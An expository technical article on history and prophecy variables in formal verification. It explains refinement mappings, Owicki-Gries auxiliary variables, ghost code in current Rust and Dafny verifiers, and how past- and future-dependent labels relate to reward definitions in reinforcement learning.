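# History and prophecy variables in specifications and in reward definitions

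## Traces, labels and refinement mappings

History variables and prophecy variables are extra state added to a formal model of a system, usually to prove something about it. A history variable records what has happened in a run of the system. A prophecy variable holds a guess about what will happen later in the run, and the model excludes runs in which the guess is wrong. Neither changes what an outside observer can see the system do. Computer scientists were already using history variables to prove programs correct when *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) introduced prophecy variables for cases where a record of the past is not enough.

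Suppose the designer of a control system requires that every alarm be preceded by a fault and that a particular request eventually be served. The first requirement concerns the past, and the second concerns the future. The designer wants to turn each into a label, a true-or-false value attached to a single step of a run. To determine these labels from the present step alone, the model must include in that step whether a fault has already occurred and whether the waiting request will be served.

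For the alarm, one added bit is enough. If the state records only whether a fault is present now and whether the alarm is ringing now, two moments can look alike even though a fault preceded only one of them. So the designer adds a Boolean that starts false, turns true when a fault occurs, and stays true. The requirement then becomes a condition on single states, that the Boolean is true whenever the alarm rings. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, works through a requirement of the same form, that a variable *x* must equal 1 before it can equal 2. TLA, his temporal logic for describing how states change over time, cannot express this in a formula that mentions only *x*. He adds a Boolean *y*, which is true if *x* equals 1 or has equalled 1 before, and a rule that lets *x* become 2 only when *y* is true.

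Recording past events cannot determine the request's label, which depends on whether the server will answer. Two runs can agree in every detail up to the present step, even if the server answers at the next step in one and crashes without ever answering in the other. Anything the model computes from the past has the same value in both runs, but the label must be true in one and false in the other. The model therefore needs a variable that may take either value when the request arrives, and a rule that excludes every run in which later events contradict that value.

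### Traces and trace properties

A state assigns a value to each variable of the model, and a trace is the infinite sequence of states that one execution produces. Lamport calls a trace a "behavior". An execution that stops still has an infinite trace, because its last state repeats forever. When only the labels matter, one can replace each state with the set of labels that are true in it. Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, treats traces this way, as infinite words whose letters are sets of atomic propositions, the basic true-or-false statements from which longer formulas are built. A trace of the control system might begin with the empty set, {fault}, the empty set again, and {alarm}.

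A trace property is a requirement that each trace meets or fails by itself. Formally, it is a set of traces, and a system satisfies the property if all the system's traces belong to the set.

The two most important classes of trace property are safety and liveness. Informally, a safety property forbids something bad, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both exactly in *Defining Liveness*. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. The alarm requirement is a safety property because once an alarm occurs without an earlier fault, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it. "Every request is eventually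 served" is a liveness property because a waiting client may still be served, however long the wait has been. The continuation can be any infinite sequence of states, even one that the system at hand could not produce.

Any finite stretch of trace that includes the answer to a particular request confirms the requirement that the request gets an answer, but no finite stretch can refute it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses the established name "guarantee" for such properties, which are the complements of safety properties. For the stronger requirement that every request gets an answer, even confirmation may take the whole infinite trace, because another request can always arrive.

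Alpern and Schneider also proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains it, which is the set of traces whose every finite prefix is also a prefix of some trace in P. Let L contain all traces except those in P̄ but outside P. The intersection of P̄ and L is then P. L is a liveness property because any finite sequence of states can be extended to a trace in L. If the sequence begins some trace in P, that trace is in L. If it begins none, no continuation lies in P̄, so every continuation is in L. The split is useful in practice because the two parts need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds in every reachable state, while a liveness proof typically uses a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever.

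### Specifications and what it means to implement one

A specification should constrain only what outsiders can observe, but hidden variables often make it much easier to write. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a queue, which is naturally described using the list of elements waiting in it, though nobody outside the queue sees that list. They split each state into a visible part *e* and an internal part *y*. The specification allows a visible trace *e*₀, *e*₁, *e*₂, … if adding some internal values *y*₀, *y*₁, *y*₂, … gives a complete trace that meets the specification.

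Hidden activity raises the problem of how to count steps. Lamport and Merz (2022), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, describe a clock that displays only the hour. If the world also contains a minute display, there are 59 steps between one change of the hour and the next that change only the minutes. A specification of the hour clock that ruled out such steps would absurdly forbid the minute display. A step that leaves all of a specification's variables unchanged is called a stuttering step. Lamport and his co-authors admit only specifications for which inserting or deleting repeated states never affects whether a trace satisfies them. Alpern and Schneider did not impose this condition. They count "the value of *x* differs in any two successive states" as a safety property, while under Abadi and Lamport's definition it is not a property at all.

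Abadi and Lamport divide a specification into a state machine and a supplementary property. The state machine consists of a possibly infinite set of states, a set of initial states, and a next-state relation listing the pairs of states between which the machine may move. It generates every infinite sequence that starts in an initial state and in which each step either follows the relation or stutters. Since it may stutter forever, a state machine can forbid moves but can never force one, and the set of complete traces it generates is always a safety property. Liveness has to come from the supplementary property, which the trace must also satisfy. For the queue, the machine ensures that elements leave in the order they arrived, and the supplementary property ensures that an attempt to add an element eventually succeeds if there is room. These definitions allow the supplementary property to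 impose safety constraints as well, which is why Abadi and Lamport's main theorem needs a condition called machine closure.

One specification implements another if every visible trace it allows is also a visible trace of the other. The implementation may be stricter. For example, a program that always serves the oldest request first implements a specification that permits any order. Liveness matters because, under this definition, a program that starts in a permitted state and never moves implements any specification that consists only of a state machine. Lampson (2020), in *Lecture 5 notes*, describes safety as what the code may do and liveness as what it must do.

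### Refinement mappings

Let S₁ be the implementation and S₂ the specification above it. To prove inclusion directly, one would take each complete trace of S₁, keep its visible part, and find internal values that make it a trace of S₂. Each of those values could depend on the entire infinite trace, including states that come later, and such a search may be very hard. The work shrinks if a single function *f* computes the state of S₂ from the current state of S₁ alone. Abadi and Lamport call *f* a refinement mapping if it meets four conditions:

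- R1. *f* leaves the visible part of every state unchanged.
- R2. *f* takes every initial state of S₁ to an initial state of S₂.
- R3. If the machine of S₁ can step from *s* to *t*, then the machine of S₂ can step from *f*(*s*) to *f*(*t*), or else *f*(*s*) and *f*(*t*) are the same state.
- R4. *f* takes every trace that S₁ allows to a trace that satisfies the supplementary property of S₂.

The first three conditions are local, since one can check R1 and R2 on single states and R3 on pairs of states. R4 concerns whole traces, but it is usually easier to prove than an arbitrary claim about infinite sequences because *f* works state by state.

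If all four conditions hold, S₁ implements S₂. Applying *f* to each state of a trace of S₁ gives a sequence that starts correctly by R2, moves correctly by R3 and satisfies the supplementary property by R4, so it is a trace of S₂. The two traces look the same to an observer by R1.

Lampson's example is a computer memory with a cache, a small fast store that holds recent values for some addresses. The specification has a single memory and no cache. The mapping takes the value at each address from the cache if the cache holds one, and from main memory otherwise. When the hardware copies a changed value from the cache back to main memory, the state of the implementation changes but its image under the mapping does not. The last clause of R3 covers such steps.

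### The averaging example

Lamport and Merz illustrate a refinement mapping with two machines that accept integers one at a time and, after each, output the average of all the integers so far. Both have the same visible variables. The variable *in* holds either the latest input or the value *rdy*, which means the machine is ready for another, and *out* holds the latest average. Machine A also keeps two numbers, *num* and *sum*, which are the count and total of the inputs already processed. Machine B instead keeps the whole sequence of inputs in a variable *seq*. B stores more than A, so a mapping from B to A only has to discard information.

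The mapping has to account for a difference in timing. B appends an input to *seq* as soon as it arrives, while A updates *num* and *sum* only when it produces the output. When *in* equals *rdy*, the mapping sets *num* to the length of *seq* and *sum* to the total of its elements. While an input is waiting, it computes both from *seq* without its last element. For the inputs 3 and −2, the values are as follows.

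| Event | *in* | *out* | *seq* in B | *num* in A | *sum* in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *rdy* | 0 | ⟨ ⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | ⟨3⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| Output | *rdy* | 3 | ⟨3⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| Input −2 | −2 | 3 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| Output | *rdy* | 1/2 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 2 | 1 |

R1 holds because the mapping leaves *in* and *out* unchanged, and the first row shows that R2 holds. R3 must hold for both input and output steps. An input step adds one element to *seq*, but the mapping does not count it until the output step, so *num* and *sum* keep their values, as A's input step requires. At the output step, *num* rises by 1 and *sum* rises by the waiting input, and the new output is their quotient in both machines. R4 holds trivially because neither machine has a supplementary property.

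The check of the output step relies on the fact that, while an input is waiting, the last element of *seq* is that input. Some conceivable states of B violate this, but B never reaches them, and Lamport and Merz restrict the check to reachable states by proving an invariant. Their printed invariant also requires *out* to be an integer, which the value 1/2 in the last row contradicts. The proof still works if *out* may be any rational number.

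The two machines have the same visible traces, so A also implements B, but there is no refinement mapping from A to B. After the inputs 3 and −2, machine A has *num* = 2, *sum* = 1 and *out* = 1/2. It is in the same state after the inputs 0 and 1, and a function cannot map that one state to both ⟨3, −2⟩ and ⟨0, 1⟩.

Abadi and Lamport give three reasons why a refinement mapping may not exist even though the implementation is correct. First, the specification may keep information about the past that the implementation does not need. For example, the specification may use a three-bit clock while the implementation only alternates between displaying 0 and 1. Second, the specification may make a choice earlier than necessary. It may fix ten arbitrary values before displaying any of them, while the implementation picks each value when displaying it. Third, the specification may take more steps.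 If its clock ticks every second and the implementation's ticks every ten seconds, the specification takes 59 hidden steps between changes of the minute, while the implementation takes five. In each case, the remedy is to add a variable to the implementation: a history variable to record the missing past, a prophecy variable to predict the early choice, or a variable that inserts stuttering steps to make up the difference in speed.

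### Terms from reinforcement learning

Labels also appear in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state that does not depend on earlier states or actions. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and *About Time* (2025) defines it as a map from the history of states and actions so far to a probability distribution over the next action. The return of a run is the sum *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return. A labelling function attaches a set of atomic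 propositions to each state, as in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), or to each combination of state, action and next state, as in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026). The classical reward function also takes a single transition, whereas *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) lets the reward depend on the whole history up to and including the current step. Under all of these definitions, a step's label and reward do not depend on anything that happens after that step.

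## Ghost and history variables record the past

The Boolean that records whether a fault has occurred is an example of a technique older than refinement mappings. In the 1970s, computer scientists proving parallel programs correct found that they often had to add variables the program did not need. Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, called these auxiliary variables and gave a rule for deleting them once the proof is complete. They wrote that such variables typically record the history of a run or indicate which part of the program is executing. They also noted that many people had seen the need independently, and that the earliest reference they could find was to work by Clint.

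### Two parallel increments

Two processes share a variable *x* that starts at 0, and each adds 1 to it in a single indivisible action, so *x* must end at 2. (If reading and writing *x* were separate actions, both processes could read 0 and write 1.) A proof whose assertions mention only *x* cannot establish that *x* ends at 2.

Owicki and Gries write {P} S {Q} to mean that if P is true before the program S runs, and S terminates, then Q is true afterwards. They first prove such a statement about each process alone, say {P₁} *x* := *x* + 1 {Q₁} and {P₂} *x* := *x* + 1 {Q₂}. They then check that the processes do not interfere, meaning that no action of one process can make false an assertion used in the other's proof. If the check succeeds, and P₁ and P₂ are true at the start of the parallel run, then Q₁ and Q₂ are true at the end.

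Suppose all four assertions mention only *x*. P₁ must be true when *x* = 0, because the program starts there. The first process turns 0 into 1, so Q₁ must be true when *x* = 1. The same argument applies to the second process, so Q₂ must also be true when *x* = 1. Since Q₁ and Q₂ are both true when *x* = 1, together they cannot imply that *x* = 2.

The difficulty is that *x* equals 1 whether only the first process has acted or only the second has. In another example of Owicki and Gries, one process adds 1 and the other adds 2, and *x* is enough because each of its values corresponds to a different set of completed additions. The process that adds 1 starts with *x* equal to 0 or 2 and ends with 1 or 3. The process that adds 2 starts with 0 or 1 and ends with 2 or 3, so only *x* = 3 satisfies both final assertions.

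For the two equal increments, one can add the missing information by giving each process a variable of its own. The program first sets *a* and *b* to 0. The first process sets *a* to 1 in the same indivisible action as its increment, and the second process does the same with *b*. The proof then has these two parts:

- {*a* = 0 and *x* = *a* + *b*} *x* := *x* + 1; *a* := 1 {*a* = 1 and *x* = *a* + *b*}
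- {*b* = 0 and *x* = *a* + *b*} *x* := *x* + 1; *b* := 1 {*b* = 1 and *x* = *a* + *b*}

The first line needs *a* = 0 because setting *a* to 1 raises *a* + *b* by 1 only if *a* was 0 before. The second process never assigns to *a*, so it cannot invalidate the first line's assertions about *a*, and its own line shows that it preserves *x* = *a* + *b*. The same reasoning works with the processes exchanged. At the end *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *x* = *a* + *b*, so *x* = 2. If a process set its auxiliary variable in a separate action, *x* = *a* + *b* would be false between the two actions and the proof would fail.

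The variable *a* equals 1 exactly when the first process has finished, so it would be unnecessary if assertions could refer directly to a process's position in its code. Lamport (1993), in *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, points out that Owicki and Gries avoid such references only by storing the position in auxiliary variables. He prefers direct references, and argues in *Control Predicates Are Better Than Dummy Variables For Reasoning About Program Control* that they make the assertions easier to construct. Malkis and Mauborgne (2011), in *On the Strength of Owicki-Gries for Resources*, describe the need to invent auxiliary variables by hand as the drawback of keeping the proofs of the processes separate.

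In a second 1976 paper, *Verifying properties of parallel programs*, Owicki and Gries apply the method to the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, so two neighbours must never eat at once. The program stores only the number of forks available to each philosopher. The proof adds a variable for each philosopher that is 1 while that philosopher eats and 0 otherwise. The invariant is that the number of forks available to a philosopher equals 2 minus the number of neighbours who are eating, and that a philosopher who is eating has 2 available. Two neighbours therefore cannot eat at once, because each would need to have 2 forks available but could have at most 1.

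### Why erasure is sound

The proof about *x*, *a* and *b* applies to a program S′ that includes the auxiliary variables *a* and *b*. To transfer the result to the original program, Owicki and Gries require that auxiliary variables appear only in assignments to auxiliary variables. An assignment to *a* may read *x*, but no assignment to *x* may read *a*, and *a* may not appear in a test that decides which instruction comes next or whether a process must wait. If S′ obeys this rule, {P} S′ {Q} holds, and P and Q do not mention the auxiliary variables, then {P} S {Q} also holds, where S is S′ with every assignment to the auxiliary variables deleted.

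To see why, suppose S′ and S run side by side, with the same starting values and with the processes taking turns in the same order. If the two runs agree so far on every program variable and on each process's position in the code, they still agree after the next instruction. An assignment to *a* changes nothing else, and any other instruction reads only program variables, so it has the same effect in both runs. Q is therefore true at the end of one run exactly if it is true at the end of the other. In the example, P is *x* = 0 and Q is *x* = 2. The argument would fail if, say, the second process skipped its increment whenever *a* was 1, because deleting *a* would then change what that process does.

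Later verifiers allow ghost code, which can be whole pieces of code that exist only for the proof. In *The Spirit of Ghost Code*, Filliâtre, Gondelman and Paskevich require that erasing ghost code make no observable difference to the program's outcome. Ghost code therefore must not change regular data, and regular computations must not use ghost data. Ghost code must also terminate. A ghost loop that ran forever would make {P} S′ {Q} true for every Q, since the statement covers only runs that end. Erasing the loop could leave a program that does end, with Q false. Owicki and Gries need no separate termination rule because they delete only assignments, so any loop in S′ remains in S.

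### Ghost state in current verifiers

In 1993 Lamport knew of no case in which anyone had used the Owicki-Gries approach to formally verify a program that people then compiled and used. Several current tools work on programs in real programming languages and automatically enforce the separation of ghost and regular code. One of them is Verus, a verifier for Rust. According to Verus' *Specification code, proof code, executable code*, every function is in one of three modes. "Spec" code describes properties of programs, "proof" code proves them, and "exec" code is ordinary Rust that the computer can run. The first two are ghost code. Variables also have modes, and according to Verus' *Variable modes*, executable code may contain ghost variables, which do not exist in the compiled program.

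*VeruSteer* (2026), a paper on repairing failed Verus proofs, explains that Verus checks this separation before it attempts any proof, then passes the remaining logical conditions to Z3, an automatic solver. Executable code that uses a value from ghost code causes a compile-time error. In the example from Verus' *Ghost code vs. exec code*, an executable function calls a spec function to duplicate a value, and Verus rejects it with "cannot call function with mode spec". The check matters because ghost code can do things that running code cannot, such as copying values freely or creating them from nothing. For example, a ghost lookup beyond the end of a sequence yields an arbitrary value, which is harmless in a proof.

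Verus removes ghost code when it builds the executable. Verus' *Ghost Erasure* shows that if an ordinary module imports a ghost function, the import fails during compilation because the function no longer exists. Verus provides a flag, switched on only during verification, to handle such cases. Creusot, another Rust verifier, has rules close to those of Filliâtre and colleagues. According to Creusot's *Ghost code*, a ghost block must terminate and may write to outside variables only if they have special ghost or snapshot types.

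Users of these tools still have to trust the software that does the erasing. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) reduces that need for Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications. The compiler replaces each assert statement with an instruction that does nothing and discards the remaining annotations as it translates the program into CakeML, a language that already has a verified compiler. The translation from Dafny to CakeML is also formally verified, so the correctness proof covers the removal of these annotations.

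### Auxiliary, ghost and history

People often use the names "auxiliary", "ghost" and "history" loosely. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, remark that history variables were sometimes called "ghost" variables. But "auxiliary" and "ghost" describe how the added state relates to the system. An auxiliary variable leaves the visible traces unchanged, and a ghost variable is one that a programmer adds to a program for the proof and that is removed before the program runs. "History" describes where the variable's value comes from, namely the present and the past.

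The variable *a* in the increment example fits all three names. A prophecy variable is auxiliary but does not record history. A counter that a login system uses to lock an account after three failed attempts records the past, but it is not auxiliary, because the system would behave differently without it. For the same reason, a record of past events that determines a learning agent's reward is not ghost state.

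Lamport found auxiliary variables in specifications written in the logic of Unity, a simple language for parallel programs. These variables were not meant to be implemented, but nothing in the specifications formally distinguished them from the real ones. He therefore considered such specifications only semi-formal.

### The conditions H1 to H5

The rule of Owicki and Gries concerns the text of a program. Abadi and Lamport give a corresponding definition for specifications, which have no program text. Let S be a specification with states Σ, initial states F, next-state relation N and supplementary property L. Let Sʰ be a second specification, with Σʰ, Fʰ, Nʰ and Lʰ, whose states are pairs (*s*, *h*), and let Π be the function that drops the added part, so that Π(*s*, *h*) = *s*. Sʰ results from adding a history variable to S if five conditions hold:

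- H1. Each state of Sʰ is a state of S together with a value of *h*. In symbols, Σʰ ⊆ Σ × H for some set H.
- H2. Dropping *h* from the initial states of Sʰ gives exactly the initial states of S: Π(Fʰ) = F.
- H3. Every step of Sʰ is a step of S or a stuttering step once one drops *h*. If ⟨(*s*, *h*), (*s*′, *h*′)⟩ ∈ Nʰ, then ⟨*s*, *s*′⟩ ∈ N or *s* = *s*′.
- H4. Whatever value *h* has, Sʰ can match every step of S. If ⟨*s*, *s*′⟩ ∈ N and (*s*, *h*) ∈ Σʰ, then there is an *h*′ ∈ H with ⟨(*s*, *h*), (*s*′, *h*′)⟩ ∈ Nʰ.
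- H5. A trace satisfies the supplementary property of Sʰ exactly if it satisfies that of S once one drops *h*: Lʰ = Π⁻¹(L).

Under these conditions S and Sʰ allow the same visible traces. Dropping *h* from a trace of Sʰ gives a trace of S, because the result starts correctly by H2, moves correctly by H3 and satisfies L by H5. Conversely, let *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … be any trace of S. By H2 there is a value *h*₀ that makes (*s*₀, *h*₀) an initial state of Sʰ. Given *h*ᵢ, if the next step belongs to N, then by H4 there is a suitable *h*ᵢ₊₁. If the next step only stutters, *h*ᵢ₊₁ can equal *h*ᵢ, a case the printed proof omits. Repeating this gives a value of *h* for every state, and the resulting trace satisfies Lʰ by H5.

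Each value in this construction depends only on the states up to that point. No choice of *h* can block a later step of S, because H4 applies to every state (*s*, *h*), whatever the value of *h*. H4 fails if, for example, *h* counts requests but takes only the values 0 to 3, and Sʰ allows a request only when *h* can rise by 1. From a state with *h* = 3, S can accept another request but Sʰ cannot, so adding *h* rules out every trace with a fourth request. Letting *h* stay at 3 when more requests arrive would satisfy H4.

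### Recovering the sequence of inputs

In the averaging example, there was no refinement mapping from machine A, which keeps only a count and a sum, to machine B, which keeps the whole sequence of inputs. Lamport and Merz make one possible by adding to A a history variable *h* that starts as the empty sequence. An input step appends the new input to *h*, and an output step leaves *h* unchanged. The table compares *h* in two runs of A, one with inputs 3 and −2 and the other with inputs 0 and 1.

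| Event | *num*, *sum*, *out* with inputs 3, −2 | *h* | *num*, *sum*, *out* with inputs 0, 1 | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | ⟨ ⟩ | 0, 0, 0 | ⟨ ⟩ |
| First input | 0, 0, 0 | ⟨3⟩ | 0, 0, 0 | ⟨0⟩ |
| Output | 1, 3, 3 | ⟨3⟩ | 1, 0, 0 | ⟨0⟩ |
| Second input | 1, 3, 3 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 1, 0, 0 | ⟨0, 1⟩ |
| Output | 2, 1, 1/2 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 2, 1, 1/2 | ⟨0, 1⟩ |

In the last row, the two runs differ only in *h*. The refinement mapping sets B's variable *seq* equal to *h* and leaves *in* and *out* unchanged. An input step then changes *seq* as B requires. For an output step, B requires the new value of *out* to be the total of *seq* divided by its length, whereas A computes (*sum* + *in*) / (*num* + 1).

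Proving that the two results agree requires an invariant, which Lamport and Merz leave to the reader. When the machine is ready for input, *h* has length *num* and total *sum*. When an input is waiting, *h* has length *num* + 1 and total *sum* + *in*. Both statements hold at the start, where everything is zero or empty. An input step appends the new input to *h* and leaves it waiting, so the second statement follows from the first. An output step adds 1 to *num* and the waiting input to *sum*, so the first statement holds again. The outputs therefore agree, and A with *h* implements B. Since adding *h* did not change the visible traces, A itself implements B.

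The paper on TLA+ gives another such pair of specifications. In both, a server tells a user whether each new integer is the highest so far, the lowest, both or neither. The first specification stores the set of all inputs, and the second stores only their minimum and maximum. These are the same after the inputs 1 and 5 as after 1, 3 and 5, so they don't determine the set, and a mapping from the second specification to the first needs a history variable that collects the inputs.

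Lamport and Merz also give a general recipe for adding a history variable *h*. The initial value of *h* is an expression in the existing variables, and each action of the machine gains an equation *h*′ = *F*. The expression *F* may use the old and new values of the existing variables and the old value of *h*. Stuttering steps leave *h* unchanged. Adding *h* never rules out a step of the original machine, because the equation always provides a new value for *h*.

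### Time stamps and random bits

Suppose a designer wants the state to include the time at which the current request arrived. If the model contains a clock, the arrival time can be a history variable whose equation copies the clock when a request arrives and otherwise keeps the old value. If the model has no clock, the trace does not determine the arrival time, because a trace fixes the order of the states but not how long each one lasted. The number of steps does not measure duration either, since stuttering steps can be added or removed freely. The designer could still number the requests in order of arrival, because that number is a function of the past.

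A random bit that the model draws when a request arrives and then keeps is harder to classify. Nʰ allows *h*′ to be either 0 or 1 at the arrival and requires *h*′ = *h* at every other step. All five of Abadi and Lamport's conditions hold, because H4 requires only that some next value exist. The bit is therefore a history variable by their definition, and adding it leaves the visible traces unchanged. Lamport and Merz's recipe excludes it because their equation fixes a single new value for each action.

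The narrower rule fits the name better, because two traces can agree on every other variable at every step and still differ in the bit, so the bit does not record anything that happened in the original model. But if the model already includes a coin toss and stores its outcome, a variable that copies the outcome is an ordinary history variable.

The bit is harmless only if no later step depends on it. Suppose the designer lets the server answer the request only if the bit is 1, and crash only if it is 0. The server can still do either in the original model, but in the extended model it cannot answer once the bit is 0, so H4 fails. One can no longer fill in the values from the start of the trace, because the right value for the bit depends on what the server does later.

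## Prophecy variables guess the future

Some correctness proofs need a variable whose right value depends on later events. In Abadi and Lamport's ten-value example, the specification picks ten values before it displays any of them, while the implementation picks each value as it displays it. An observer sees ten arbitrary values either way, so the implementation is correct. But a refinement mapping would have to compute all ten values from the implementation's state before the first one appears, and that state is the same whichever values follow. A history variable cannot supply the values, because it records only past steps and the implementation has not picked them yet.

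In a later note on the paper by Abadi and Lamport, Lamport recalls that the idea of a prophecy variable began with Jim Saxe, who found a simple example that history variables could not handle. Saxe devised a more complicated rule for refinement mappings to handle it. Lamport realized he could keep the ordinary rule by adding a new kind of variable, whose value is a guess about what will happen later. Nancy Lynch rediscovered Saxe's rule some years later and used it to write refinement proofs without prophecy variables.

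Suppose the ten values are decimal digits and the specification picks them all in its initial state. A prophecy variable *p*, added to the implementation, holds the list of digits still to be displayed. At the start, *p* may be any list of ten digits. The machine may display only the first digit on the list, and displaying it removes it from the list. A history variable records the digits already displayed, and the refinement mapping joins the two lists to obtain the specification's ten values. The machine can still display any sequence of ten digits, because *p* can start as that sequence.

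### The conditions P1 to P6

Let S again be a specification with states Σ, initial states F, next-state relation N and supplementary property L. Let Sᵖ be a specification, with Σᵖ, Fᵖ, Nᵖ and Lᵖ, whose states are pairs (*s*, *p*). The function Π drops the guess *p*, and Π⁻¹(*s*) is the set of all states of Sᵖ that contain *s*. In the simplest version of Abadi and Lamport's definition, Sᵖ results from adding a prophecy variable to S if six conditions hold:

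- P1 (as H1). Each state of Sᵖ is a state of S together with a guess: Σᵖ ⊆ Σ × P for some set P.
- P2′. A state of Sᵖ is initial exactly if it is initial in S once one drops *p*: Fᵖ = Π⁻¹(F).
- P3 (as H3). Every step of Sᵖ is a step of S or a stuttering step once one drops *p*.
- P4′. Whatever the guess after a step of S, some guess before the step leads to it. If ⟨*s*, *s*′⟩ ∈ N and (*s*′, *p*′) ∈ Σᵖ, then there is a *p* ∈ P with ⟨(*s*, *p*), (*s*′, *p*′)⟩ ∈ Nᵖ.
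- P5 (as H5). The supplementary property ignores the guess: Lᵖ = Π⁻¹(L).
- P6. Every state of S carries at least one guess and only finitely many. For each *s* ∈ Σ, the set Π⁻¹(*s*) is finite and nonempty.

H4 requires that every value of *h* before a step has a suitable value after it. P4′ reverses this in time, so every guess after a step must have a suitable guess before it. In the digit example, if the machine displays 7 and the list afterwards is ⟨2, 5⟩, then the list before was ⟨7, 2, 5⟩. P2′ is stricter than H2 because H2 lets the designer fix the starting value of *h*, while P2′ requires every guess that can accompany an initial state to be possible at the start.

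P6 has no counterpart among the history conditions. It is needed to show that S and Sᵖ have the same visible traces. Dropping *p* from a trace of Sᵖ gives a trace of S, as with history variables. For the converse, take a trace *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … of S and cut it off at step *n*. By P6, some guess *p*ₙ can accompany *s*ₙ. By P4′, there is a guess *p*ₙ₋₁ such that Sᵖ can step from (*s*ₙ₋₁, *p*ₙ₋₁) to (*s*ₙ, *p*ₙ), and repeating this argument leads back to *p*₀. If a step only stutters, the guess stays the same. The pair (*s*₀, *p*₀) is an initial state by P2′, whatever *p*₀ is.

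This procedure finds correct guesses for any finite beginning of the trace. An infinite trace, however, has no last state from which to work backwards, and the guesses found for *n* = 10 may differ from those found for *n* = 11. Under P6, only finitely many guesses can accompany each state, so at least one guess for *s*₀ must begin arbitrarily long correct sequences. Let *p*₀ be one such guess. For the same reason, at least one guess for *s*₁ must continue *p*₀ in arbitrarily long correct sequences, and *p*₁ can be any such guess. Repeating the choice gives a guess for every state of the trace. Mathematicians call this argument König's lemma. History variables do not need it because every trace has a first state from which to work forwards.

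The digit example satisfies P6 because there are only 10ᵏ lists of *k* digits. If the values could be any integers, each state would have infinitely many lists, and *p* would not meet the definition.

### A counter that stops below 10

Abadi and Lamport illustrate the conditions with a machine that counts up from 0 and stops at some number below 10. Its state (*i*, *b*) consists of the displayed number *i* and a hidden Boolean *b*, which is f until the machine stops and t afterwards. From (*i*, f), the machine can count to (*i* + 1, f) if *i* is less than 9, or stop by moving to (*i*, t).

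The prophecy variable *j* holds a guess of how many counting steps remain. The extended machine has the states (*i*, f, *j*) with *i* + *j* < 10 and the states (*i*, t, 0). Each counting step lowers *j* by 1, and the machine can stop only when *j* = 0. The table compares a run that stops at 2 with a run that stops at 3.

| Step | (*i*, *b*) when stopping at 2 | *j* | (*i*, *b*) when stopping at 3 | *j* |
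|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, f) | 2 | (0, f) | 3 |
| 1 | (1, f) | 1 | (1, f) | 2 |
| 2 | (2, f) | 0 | (2, f) | 1 |
| 3 | (2, t) | 0 | (3, f) | 0 |
| 4 | (2, t) | 0 | (3, t) | 0 |

Up to step 2, the runs differ only in *j*. The original machine chooses at each number whether to continue, while the extended machine chooses in its initial state how far to go.

P4′ holds because one can always compute the earlier guess from the later one. If the machine counts from 5 to 6 and the guess is then *j*, the guess before was *j* + 1. P6 holds because only the guesses from 0 to 9 − *i* can accompany (*i*, f), and only 0 can accompany (*i*, t). (Abadi and Lamport's set of states includes every natural number *i*, which would violate P6 from 10 upwards. Limiting *i* to the numbers from 0 to 9 repairs this without changing any run.)

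H4 does not hold, so *j* is not a history variable. The original machine can count from (6, f) to (7, f), but the extended machine cannot count from (6, f, 0), because the guess would have to fall to −1. Abadi and Lamport's definition still lets the extended machine stop by moving to (6, t, 0), although they write that it cannot take a forward step from (6, f, 0). The extended machine can still reach 7 from (6, f, 1), (6, f, 2) and (6, f, 3), so the visible traces remain the same.

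Strictly speaking, *j* is an upper bound. A state machine may stutter forever, so a run that starts with *j* = 3 may halt at *j* = 1 without ever setting *b* to t. If the counter had no limit, each state could have infinitely many guesses, and adding *j* would rule out the run that counts forever.

### Predicting the next action

These prophecy variables look like history variables with time running backwards, and Lamport and Merz call them elegant. But they report that defining the right variable was challenging even in simple examples, and that they never managed it for a realistic example. Abadi later proposed techniques to make defining the variables easier, but Lamport and Merz found the techniques hard to understand and the variables still too hard to use.

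In their 2017 paper on TLA+, Lamport and Merz introduced a replacement that predicts which of several actions the machine will take next. An action is a kind of step, such as receiving an input or sending a particular message. Suppose the machine has an action Aᵢ for each *i* in a set P, and perhaps other actions as well. To add a variable *p* that predicts which of the Aᵢ will occur next, one changes the machine as follows:

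1. Let *p* start with any value in P.
2. Allow an Aᵢ step only if *p* = *i*, and let *p* take any value in P afterwards.
3. Let every other action leave *p* unchanged.

Adding *p* does not eliminate any trace of the original machine. Given any such trace, one can look ahead from each state to the next Aᵢ step and set *p* to that *i*. If no such step follows, *p* can keep any value. This argument uses the complete trace, so the guesses don't have to be built up from longer and longer prefixes, and P may be infinite.

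Lamport and Merz apply the recipe to their averaging machine A, but hide the input so that an observer sees only *out*. Machine C works like A but can also undo an input it has not yet processed. An undo step sets *in* back to *rdy* and leaves the count, total and output unchanged. Both machines have the same visible traces because an input followed by an undo changes nothing an observer can see.

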